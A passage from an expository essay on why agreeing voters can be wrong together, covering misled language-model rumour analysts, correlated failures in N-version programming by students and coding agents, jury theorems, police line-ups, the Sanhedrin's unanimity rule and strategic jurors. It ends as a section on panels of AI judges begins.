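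Hu and colleagues then tried two ways of reaching a joint decision. In the first, a panel accepted a rumour if at least three of its five analysts did. The panels accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. In the second, another language model acted as judge, with access to the feed and all five analysts' reports. It accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. In one case, all five analysts concluded that a particular police officer was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack, and the judge agreed. The posts placed the officer at the scene early on and later reported his death, but did not give the order in which people died.

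The majority figures suggest that the analysts' errors were strongly correlated. Individual acceptance rates, averaged over the models in each family, ranged from 65% to 77%. If five analysts each independently accepted rumours 65% of the time, a majority would accept 76% of the rumours, more than any family's panels did. The panels' rates were instead close to the individual rates, as one would expect if the analysts mostly accepted and rejected the same rumours.

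The feeds were meant to mislead, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary evidence misleads. An ideal reader would have answered that the feeds did not establish the rumour, whereas even an ideal observer would be wrong about the hair at the crime scene. Most analysts misread the feeds, so the assumption that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly failed. When that assumption fails, adding more jurors of the same kind makes the majority more likely to be wrong, but a better reader could get the answer right from the same evidence.

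A follow-up test gives some support to this diagnosis. Hu and colleagues used a separate program to check whether any single post would establish the claim by itself. If none would, and the feed strongly promoted the claim, the analyst received a warning. Analysts could also now answer "uncertain". With the feeds unchanged, the warnings and the new option raised the accuracy of four models on 158 rumours and 80 other claims by 11 to 29 percentage points, and by 6 to 14 points when fictional names replaced the real ones. Some of the gain may come from greater caution rather than better reading, since a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66%, and none of the four scored above 77% even with the warnings.

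## Questions that are harder than others: separate programming teams and human crowds

The language models in the rumour experiment all read a feed designed to mislead them. Voters can also be wrong together when nobody misleads them and each works alone, because some questions are harder than others. The best-known evidence comes from software engineering.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

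In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. Engineers had long installed critical hardware in triplicate, but copies of one program would all contain the same mistakes, so the versions have to be different programs. People who calculated the benefit usually assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

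Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives radar readings as points in a plane, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

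Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also gives. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

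Knight and Leveson's counts are detailed enough to work out how every pair and trio of programs would have performed. The figures below are averages per million inputs.

| Event | If failures were independent | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A single program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both of two programs fail | 0.36 | 13 |
| At least two of three fail | 1.1 | 37 |
| All three fail | 0.00016 | 1.1 |

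A majority vote among three programs therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of 19, which is useful but far below the factor of about 640 expected if the programs failed independently. The gap was much wider for complete failure, since all three programs failed together about 7,000 times as often as independent programs would have.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the programs compared numbers with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on those 37 inputs.

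Knight and Leveson blame the common faults on gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Shared teachers don't explain the faults either, since all those analysed occurred in programs from both universities. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

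### The dispute

The experiment angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent it, and several former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later UCLA study of six programs, which found hardly any identical faults.

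Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that the UCLA study counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided, although two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They add that the UCLA programmers worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms, so their programs had less room to differ. Their strongest evidence is a NASA study whose results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. In that study, four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part.

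One objection matters more for unanimous verdicts than for majorities. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the failing programs give the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson reply that a system which needs an answer and gets none has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but some systems can safely stop when programs disagree. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if their results differed. In such a system the danger is an identical error, so the table's figures for complete failure are upper limits on the frequency of unanimous errors. Voters choosing between two answers lack this protection, because any two who are wrong agree with each other.

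Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence was false for this particular problem, so predictions based on it would be too optimistic. They did not conclude that voting was useless.

### Inputs of unequal difficulty

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Their central quantity is θ(x), the share of potential hires whose programs would fail on input x. If programmers are hired at random, their programs behave like interchangeable voters with q = 1 − θ(x), so the covariance of their failures is the variance of θ. The failures are independent only if that variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult. Programs do not come closer to meeting this condition just because they rarely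 fail. If a population of programmers handles 99% of inputs perfectly but struggles with the rest, the inputs differ in difficulty and the failures are correlated.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the loss of reliability with a hypothetical population of programs. On 99% of inputs no program fails, and on the rest between 1% and 10% of programs fail, so the average failure rate is two in 10,000. A majority vote of five programs cuts that rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently. Getting the rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough with independent failures.

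These results are averages over all the teams one might hire. Two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs, and the pair then does better than it would if their failures were independent.

One might try to make that happen on purpose. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If the failure probabilities on an input are θ_A for one method and θ_B for the other, the chance that both programs fail is

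$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose programs written by method A fail 4% of the time on one half of the inputs and never on the other half, and method B has the opposite pattern. Two programs written by the same method fail together on 0.08% of inputs, twice as often as independent ones. A program by A and a program by B never do. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case, and notes that the covariance is unlikely to be negative in practice. People who use different methods still tend to find the same things hard.

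Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether separately written software is worth using. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that diverse software brings some gain in reliability, but that it is hard to establish how much for a particular system.

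### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 language models, five programming tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. The others had 429 joint failures, far more than the 115 predicted under independence. Two of the fifteen conditions concern the smallest circle that encloses three points, and most of the failures occurred because many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the tool or the language offered little protection. Among pairs of programs that were written with different tools and both sometimes failed, more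 than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped on average, with a single program failing on 387 inputs and a majority of three on 131. But a vote cannot correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs make it, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs.

In both experiments, however, a majority vote of *all* the programs would have been right every time. At most eight of the students' 27 programs failed on the same input, and over half of the agents' programs never failed. Some inputs were hard, in that unusually many programs failed on them, but none was misleading enough to make most programs fail. As long as that remains true, correlation only increases the number of versions needed for a reliable majority.

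### Why competence on a particular question is unknowable

In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that the theorem's independence and competence assumptions are not justified together, although an argument about a panel of judges appears to support both. Each judge seems competent because misleading cases are exceptions, so over the whole range of criminal cases each is right more often than wrong. The judges also seem independent because, once we fix the case with all its evidence and the discussion before the vote, nothing remains that could make one judge's vote informative about another's.

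Each half of the argument is sound, but the two use different probabilities. The first is about a case drawn at random from a large class, and the second is about one fixed case. The judges are competent on a random case but not independent, because one judge's error suggests that the case may be misleading. They are independent once the case is fixed, but then we no longer have grounds for calling them competent.

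Voters may be highly competent on a fixed case, but an observer cannot know that they are. Suppose a defendant cries out "I am guilty", which may be true or may be a lie to protect the real murderer. An observer can predict that nearly all the judges will vote to convict, so each judge's probability of being right is close to 1 if the confession is true and close to 0 if it is false. The observer cannot tell which without knowing whether the defendant did it, and in that case there would be no need for judges. Dietrich remarks that finding out whether voters are competent on a particular problem may be harder than finding the right answer.

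The same goes for a unanimous vote, which is good evidence that q is near one end of its range on this question but does not show which end. Our confidence that it is the upper end has to come from experience with other questions.

### The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution, published in 2013, drops the assumption that voters are competent on every question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, their Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem has two premises. The first is conditional independence, given everything that influences more than one voter. The second is a tendency to competence, the condition that earlier ruled out reversals in majority accuracy. It requires that all voters have the same q, and that q equals ½ + x at least as often as ½ − x for every x above zero.

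The accuracy of an odd-sized majority therefore never falls as voters join. It approaches the limit found earlier, which is the probability that q is above one half plus half the probability that q is exactly one half. This limit is below 1 unless q is always above one half.

When judging whether voters are independent, one should sometimes hold the correct answer fixed too, even if it influences nobody. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that a jury theorem needs voters to be independently *right*, which requires more than forming their opinions independently. For example, next year's recession cannot influence this year's forecasts. But if nine forecasters all lean towards predicting one, they will mostly be right together or wrong together, depending on what the economy does.

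Eckhardt and Lee had already proved in 1985 that, under essentially the same condition as the tendency to competence, a majority of several programs is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

The theorem does not cover unanimous verdicts, but its premises imply a limited guarantee about them. Suppose one question has q = ½ + x and another has q = ½ − x. A panel is as likely to be unanimously right on the first as unanimously wrong on the second, and as likely to be unanimously wrong on the first as unanimously right on the second. Over the pair, its unanimous verdicts are therefore wrong exactly half the time, and adding easy questions can only lower that share. So if voters tend to competence, unanimous verdicts are at least as likely to be right as wrong. This is a very weak guarantee for a panel whose nine members all agree, and it is lost if voters do not tend to competence.

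### When more agreement means less reliability

Suppose each voter's probability q of being right is 0.8 on 90% of questions and 0.1 on the other 10%. Each voter's overall competence is then 0.73, and the correlation between voters' errors is 0.22. Among questions of the same kind, the voters' errors are independent, but on one question in ten each voter is very likely to be wrong.

A panel of nine is unanimously right on an easy question with probability 0.8⁹, or 13.4%, and unanimously wrong on a misleading one with probability 0.9⁹, or 38.7%. Weighted by how common each kind of question is, these come to 12.1% and 3.9% of all questions. Unanimous mistakes on easy questions and unanimous successes on misleading ones are rare enough to ignore. The unanimity error rate is therefore 3.9/16.0, or about 24%.

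| Voters | Majority accuracy | Share of questions with a unanimous vote | Unanimity error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 54% | 15% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 16% | 24% |
| 25 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 68% |

Majority accuracy rises towards 90%, as the limit formula predicts. It rises even though the example violates the tendency to competence, since no questions with q = 0.9 offset those with q = 0.1. That condition is sufficient for rising accuracy but not necessary. Unanimous verdicts first become more reliable and then much less so. A panel of nine is right only 76% of the time when it is unanimous, whereas its majority is right 91% of the time when it splits.

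In a panel of two or three, many unanimous mistakes are chance errors on easy questions, and another voter will usually disagree. As voters are added, these errors become rare, and almost all the remaining unanimous mistakes are on misleading questions. A new voter joins the wrong side on a misleading question with probability 0.9, but joins the right side on an easy question with probability only 0.8. Each additional voter then breaks up a larger share of the correct unanimous verdicts than of the wrong ones.

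For a large panel, the odds that a unanimous verdict is wrong are close to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9^n}{0.9\times0.8^n}=\frac19\left(\frac98\right)^n$$

Every extra voter multiplies them by 9/8. From 19 voters on, a unanimous verdict is more likely to be wrong than right.

The general condition for this reversal follows in the same way. Suppose there are finitely many kinds of question, and let q_max and q_min be the highest and lowest values of q among them. As n grows, the unanimous right answers come almost entirely from questions with q_max and the unanimous wrong ones from questions with q_min, so the odds of error are eventually proportional to

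$$\left(\frac{1-q_{\min}}{q_{\max}}\right)^n$$

The unanimity error rate tends to 100% as voters are added if 1 − q_min is greater than q_max, meaning that voters agree more strongly on the most misleading questions than on the easiest ones. If they agree equally strongly on both, the rate settles at a level that depends on how common each kind of question is. For example, if q were 0.9 on a tenth of the questions, 0.8 on eight tenths and 0.1 on the last tenth, voters would tend to competence, and the rate would rise from 14% with three voters to 21% with nine and 41% with 25, approaching 50% as more were added.

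Making the misleading questions rarer delays this trend but does not reverse it. If they make up 1% of questions instead of 10%, and q is 0.8 on all the rest, unanimous verdicts are wrong only 3% of the time with nine voters, but more than half the time with 40. A rare failure of procedure, such as a contaminated sample, can have the same effect as a rare misleading question.

A few very easy questions are enough to prevent the reversal when there are many voters. If q is 0.95 on a tenth of the questions, 0.8 on eight tenths and 0.1 on the rest, the unanimity error rate climbs to about 22% with 17 voters, then falls to 6% with 50. Real sets of questions nearly always include some that everybody gets right, so I would not expect a rate near 100% outside specially selected sets. But the rate can still rise for panels of ordinary size, and removing the easy questions before the vote makes the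 rise worse.

### Philadelphia and Columbia

Misleading questions are easy to find among ordinary facts. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most people also said yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

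Giving more weight to confident voters would do little to fix this, because those who were wrong about Philadelphia were roughly as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues show that the difficulty would remain even if everybody reasoned perfectly. In their model, two thirds of respondents say yes with confidence 2/3 and one third say no with confidence 5/6 for both cities. The correct answers are opposite, so no rule based only on votes and confidence can get both right.

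Their solution is to also ask each person how others will answer, and to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predict. In the model, if Philadelphia were the capital, about 95% of people would say so. Because it is not, 67% do. Respondents don't know which is the case, so they predict something in between, on average 81%. The actual 67% is lower than predicted, so the method selects "no". For Columbia, people would seldom say yes if it were not the capital, so the average prediction is only 42%. The actual figure, again 67%, is higher than predicted, so the method selects "yes".

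Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions shown to dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions.

The artworks show how experts can form a misleading majority without reasoning badly. An average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so it is sensible for an unsure person to guess low. When everyone does this, the vote counts the same background knowledge once per person, which is another case of overcounting widespread evidence.

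The rule works by picking out a minority who know better, so it cannot help with a unanimous verdict. If everybody answers yes, the share of yes votes is 100%, and no prediction can be higher, so "yes" cannot be less popular than expected.

Questions like the one about Philadelphia are also a bigger problem for majority votes in large crowds than for unanimous panels. If two thirds of people get a question wrong, the majority of a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong, but nine people picked at random will all get it wrong only 2.6% of the time.

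### Confidence follows consensus

The psychologist Asher Koriat found that the Philadelphia pattern is general. In tasks with two possible answers, people tend to be more confident when they choose the more common answer, whether or not it is correct. Confidence is therefore a good guide to accuracy on questions that most people get right, but a bad one on questions that most people get wrong. In *When are two heads better than one and why?* (2012), Koriat paired people up and took the more confident partner's answer. These answers were more accurate than those of individuals where the majority was right, and less accurate where it was wrong. Koriat argues that people draw on much the same clues and feel confident when the clues that come to mind agree. On this account, confidence reflects the consistency of the shared clues, which also produces consensus.

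If nine people agree and are all confident, their confidence is therefore not a separate reason to believe them. They would be confident on a strongly misleading question as well as on an easy one.

To learn how often a crowd's unanimous answers are wrong, someone has to check a sample of them against a source the crowd did not use, such as an atlas for state capitals or a biopsy for skin lesions. Recruiting more people of the same kind would mostly reproduce the original answers. The sample also has to be fairly large. If a check of 30 randomly chosen unanimous answers finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300 answers with no errors.

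## Unanimous witnesses and unanimous courts

A unanimous answer can be wrong because the question was misleading, or because the procedure for collecting the votes failed. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses procedures that usually work but have a small chance of failing for everyone at once. It shows that beyond a certain number of witnesses, each further witness who agrees with the rest should lower our confidence. This reversal has the same cause as the one for misleading questions, except that the rare event is a failure of the procedure.

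### A police line-up

In a police line-up, a witness tries to pick out the criminal from a group containing one suspect and several people whom nobody suspects. Gunn and colleagues take their error rates from an experiment by Foster and colleagues (1994), who showed people a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 52% of witnesses picked the right person. When the culprit was absent, 80% still picked somebody. Gunn and colleagues assume that these mistaken witnesses chose at random among six people, so an innocent suspect would be picked with probability 0.8/6, or 0.133.

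A line-up can be biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description or because the officers drop hints. Gunn and colleagues assume that in a biased line-up each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not the suspect is guilty. They also assume that a bias affects either all the witnesses or none, that the witnesses are otherwise independent, and that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the witnesses are consulted.

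Let c be the chance that the line-up is biased. If the suspect is guilty, n witnesses all pick the suspect with probability (1 − c)0.52ⁿ + c·0.9ⁿ. If the suspect is innocent, 0.133 replaces 0.52. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of guilt after n unanimous identifications is

$$\frac{(1-c)\,0.52^n+c\,0.9^n}{(1-c)\,(0.52^n+0.133^n)+2c\,0.9^n}$$

With a 1% chance of bias, three witnesses all pick a guilty suspect with probability 0.1465 and an innocent one with probability 0.0096, so the probability of guilt is 0.1465/0.1561, or 94%. Ten witnesses all pick a guilty suspect with probability 0.0049 and an innocent one with probability 0.0035, so the probability of guilt falls to about 58%.

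| Unanimous witnesses | Guilt, if bias is impossible | Guilt, if 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased | Guilt, if 1 in 100 is biased | Chance that this line-up was biased, if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 54% | 50% | 99.9% |

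The last column explains the decline. When the suspect is guilty, all ten witnesses pick him in only about one fair line-up in 700, but in about one biased line-up in three. Ten identifications are therefore strong evidence of bias, and in a biased line-up they give no information about guilt. The probability of guilt falls towards its starting value of 50% but never below it, so unanimity stops being evidence of guilt but does not become evidence of innocence.

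If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten give less assurance than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable, which would require a rate of bias below about 0.7%. Gunn and colleagues suspect that rates under 1% are optimistic, because a British official report noted in 1976 that when line-ups go wrong, mistaken witnesses tend to pick the same member.

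Sharing a bias weakens the witnesses' combined evidence much more than the frequency of bias does. Suppose the police arrange a new line-up for each witness, and each line-up independently has a 1% chance of being biased. Each witness is as likely to be misled as before, but ten identifications now give odds of about 500,000 to 1 in favour of guilt, compared with 1.4 to 1 when all ten witnesses see the same line-up.

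When witnesses share a line-up, some disagreement among them makes guilt more probable. If nine of the ten witnesses pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is 82%, and if eight do, it is 97%. It is highest, at 99.6%, when only six do. Fair line-ups with a guilty suspect often produce a result like that, but biased line-ups and fair line-ups with an innocent suspect almost never do.

### When agreement should lower confidence

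*Research reveals the problem with 'overwhelming evidence'* (Nelson, 2016) quotes Derek Abbott, one of the researchers, who explains that twenty agreeing witnesses would be suspicious because witnesses at line-ups are wrong almost half the time, so about half of the twenty should be wrong. This is only part of the reason. Without any chance of bias, twenty identifications would be very surprising, but they would still be overwhelming evidence of guilt, because they would be far more surprising if the suspect were innocent. Agreement lowers confidence only if some other explanation, such as bias, makes agreement more likely.

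The decline in the line-up happens because a witness is more likely to pick the suspect when the procedure has failed (0.9) than when it is working and the suspect is guilty (0.52). If the two probabilities were equal, the odds of guilt would rise with each witness but never exceed 1/c, which is 100 to 1 when the chance of failure, c, is 1%.

Abbott's example of trustworthy unanimity is a line-up of bananas and one apple. If a million people are asked to point out the apple and all do, nobody should suspect a bias. People so rarely get such a question wrong that a failure could not make them agree much more often than they already do. Suppose each person is right 99.9% of the time, except in the 1% of cases where the test has failed and everyone gives the same answer whatever the truth. Twenty unanimous answers are then right 99% of the time. A million is a less suitable number, though, because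 at that error rate about a thousand people should answer wrongly, and a unanimous result would suggest that somebody had tampered with the count.

Gunn and colleagues also give an example from cryptography in which confidence levels off instead of falling. Many security systems need to check that a large number is prime. Each round of the Rabin–Miller test passes a non-prime number with probability at most 1/4, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to 4⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻¹²⁸. But a cosmic ray may flip a bit of the program in the computer's memory and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of such a fault at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. After about 21 rounds, the fault is the larger danger. Further rounds then barely help, since they all run on the same faulty program, but error-correcting memory does. A long run of passes is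 not evidence of a fault, because a true prime also passes every round.

Confidence can also recover after falling if the failed procedure still provides some information. Suppose witnesses at a biased line-up pick a guilty suspect with probability 0.95 and an innocent one with probability 0.85. With a 1% chance of bias, the probability of guilt is 95% after three unanimous witnesses and drops to 79% after ten, then rises to 90% after twenty and 97% after thirty. By then the line-up is almost certainly biased, but there are enough witnesses that their combined identifications are strong evidence of guilt even so.

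If failures are more common in one kind of case, a failure is evidence that the case is of that kind. Gunn and colleagues make this point about a laboratory test of where a Roman pot was made, but it also applies to line-ups. If 80% of biased line-ups had a guilty suspect, the probability of guilt would eventually settle at 80% instead of 50%.

All these results depend on c and on how witnesses behave when the procedure has failed, and neither is easy to measure. Gunn and colleagues chose the figure of 0.9 for their example. They also treat a line-up as either fair or badly biased. Real line-ups probably have many degrees of bias, and Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends heavily on how common each degree is.

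### The court that could not convict unanimously

Gunn and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and could convict by 13 votes to 10, but if all 23 judges condemned the defendant, it had to acquit.

In Gunn and colleagues' model, half of all defendants are guilty. A judge votes to condemn a guilty defendant with probability 0.75 and an innocent one with probability 0.14. These two probabilities are estimates of the accuracy of modern juries, which Gunn and colleagues apply to single judges. If the trial is biased, each judge votes to condemn with probability 0.95, a figure they call arbitrary. They add that the judges' discussions would have made the votes less independent, so the exact results are unlikely to be right.

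If 1% of trials are biased, a defendant condemned by 13 of the 23 judges is guilty with probability 99.99%. The probability is still 99% with 20 votes to condemn, but it falls to 79% with 22 and 59% with all 23.

The model supports distrust of unanimity better than it supports the Sanhedrin's rule of acquitting after a unanimous vote to convict. A vote of 22 to 1 for conviction is also suspicious, yet the Sanhedrin could convict on it. The judges in a biased trial all condemn the defendant only 31% of the time (0.95²³), so the rule prevents only about three in ten wrongful convictions. A court that wanted guilt to be at least 99% probable would also have to disregard majorities of 21 and 22 for conviction. Gunn and colleagues recommend more generally that a decision rule should have an upper threshold as well as a lower one where a shared failure is possible.

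The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, Rav Kahana states the rule, and the text explains it by the tradition that a court must wait overnight before it condemns anyone, in case a judge thinks of an argument for acquittal. If every judge already favours conviction, nobody is left to look for such an argument, so the delay would be pointless. Gunn and colleagues instead take the rule to mean that unanimity is a sign of undiscovered evidence for the defence.

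*The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) describes how later commentators disagreed about the rule. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, in the nineteenth century, came closest to the statistical argument. Judges of the Sanhedrin had to be clever enough to argue for almost anything, so if none of them had argued for the defendant, Chajes suspected collusion. Judah Loew, in the sixteenth century, held that a court's task was to look for innocence, so a court that had found nothing to say for the defendant was not acting as a court. The medieval scholar Meir Halevi Abulafia read the rule the opposite way. The word usually translated as "acquit" can also mean "send away", and Abulafia took it to mean that the court should send a unanimously condemned defendant to execution at once, because no doubt remained. Commentators also disputed whether the rule applied to courts of 23 judges or only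 to the Great Sanhedrin of 71.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models the suspicion of collusion formally. With a small probability, somebody powerful has captured the court, and all the judges vote to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Otherwise they vote independently. A single dissent proves that the court has not been captured, so an 8–1 vote can be stronger evidence of guilt than a 9–0 vote. With nine judges of competence 0.7, even prior odds and a 1% chance of capture, an 8–1 vote to convict gives odds of 377 to 1 in favour of guilt, while a 9–0 vote gives only 5 to 1. If capture were impossible, the 9–0 vote would give 2,050 to 1. For these judges, the 8–1 vote is the stronger evidence whenever the chance of capture is above about one in 11,400.

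Dewan's main argument for the rule is that it deters capture, since a captor gains nothing from a unanimous conviction that leads to an acquittal. But a captor who knows the rule can order one judge to dissent. If captured courts always did this, an 8–1 vote would give odds of only 16 to 1, and a 9–0 vote would again give odds of 2,050 to 1. Dewan replies that the Sanhedrin made a sham dissent risky by recording the judges' reasons and giving them a night to reconsider. The argument does not extend to captors who only need a majority. After Poland's governing party packed the Constitutional Tribunal from 2015, for example, some judges continued to dissent.

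Knowing the rule also changes how honest judges vote. If 22 judges have voted to condemn, a twenty-third vote to condemn would free the defendant. Dewan shows that a last judge who wants a conviction should therefore vote to acquit. This lets an honest court convict even when every judge believes the defendant is guilty, but it means that a lone vote to acquit no longer shows that any judge had doubts.

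### Jurors who vote against their own evidence

Voting against one's own opinion to get the right result is called strategic voting. It also happens, in the opposite direction, when the law requires a unanimous vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that this requirement can weaken protection for the innocent rather than strengthen it, even if the procedure is sound and the jurors' evidence is independent.

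In their model, the jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each has a private clue that points to the truth with probability p, and they vote without discussion. Suppose there are nine jurors, p is 0.7, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the jurors consider a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

A juror whose clue points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eight all vote to convict, since otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. If the others vote according to their clues, then in that case eight clues point to guilt and one to innocence. The odds of guilt are 377 to 1, so the juror should vote to convict.

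The same reasoning applies to every juror, so honest voting is not stable. But if all the jurors always voted to convict, their votes would contain no information, and each juror would do better to rely on their own clue. In equilibrium, no juror can gain by changing strategy alone. Jurors whose clues point to guilt always vote to convict, and the others vote to convict with a probability that leaves them indifferent between the two verdicts. With nine jurors, that probability is about 77%.

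| Rule and jury | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Convictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 9, honest votes | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Unanimity of 9, honest votes | 0.002% | 96% | 0.05% |
| Unanimity of 9, strategic votes | 20% | 48% | 28% |
| Unanimity of a very large jury, strategic votes | 23% | 47% | 30% |

The strategic jury of nine does worse than a simple majority on both kinds of error. Wrongful convictions become more frequent as the jury grows, rising from 14% of innocent defendants with three jurors to 20% with nine and almost 23% in the limit. Under the indifference condition, a juror with a clue for innocence is undecided only if the other jurors' votes to convict, however many there are, together provide exactly as much evidence as one clue for guilt. Each vote therefore carries less information in a larger jury, and a unanimous conviction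 by a thousand jurors is hardly more reliable than one juror's clue.

Jurors who require stronger proof convict fewer innocent people, but they still convict some. If they want to convict only when guilt is at least 90% probable, a very large jury convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants and acquits 90% of guilty ones. Of its convictions, 4.5% are wrong.

This result can also hold when jurors' impressions vary in strength, rather than pointing simply to guilt or innocence. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of error goes to zero under any rule that requires a fixed share of votes below 100%, but not under unanimity. Unanimity fails in this way whenever there is a limit to how strongly one juror's impression can point to guilt or innocence. They also mention laboratory experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey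 that were roughly consistent with the predictions of the simpler model.

The weakest assumption is that jurors do not talk. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds either limited communication or the possibility of a mistrial, and finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly in this setting, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Duggan and Martinelli point out that in the simple model, one non-binding straw vote is enough to share all the clues, which would make the nine jurors as accurate as a simple majority of honest voters.

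Allowing mistrials helps because a single vote can then change the outcome in two situations. If the other eight jurors vote to convict, a vote to acquit causes a mistrial. If the other eight vote to acquit, a vote to convict causes one. When the others vote honestly, a juror whose clue points to innocence is more than twice as likely to be in the second situation as in the first, so that juror has good reason to vote honestly too.

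Feddersen and Pesendorfer's error rates are not a forecast for actual trials, because real jurors talk to each other and many legal systems retry a defendant after a hung jury. But discussion removes the problem only if jurors report their evidence honestly, and jurors who disagree about how much proof a conviction needs may have reason to misreport it in a straw vote. In an interview about later research on deliberation, Feddersen said that a unanimity rule seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought (Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

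## Panels of AI judges

Language models on a panel usually vote without conferring, so their shared mistakes come mainly from common causes, such as similar training data or a misleadingly worded question. Models are cheap enough that researchers can ask a whole panel a thousand questions and count how often all the members are wrong on the same question.

### Why evaluators poll several models

Developers often need to grade thousands of free-text answers. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many developers use a strong language model as the judge. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) noted in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that GPT-4, the usual choice at the time, was expensive and that models tend to favour their own outputs. They replaced it with a panel of three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, each from a different company.

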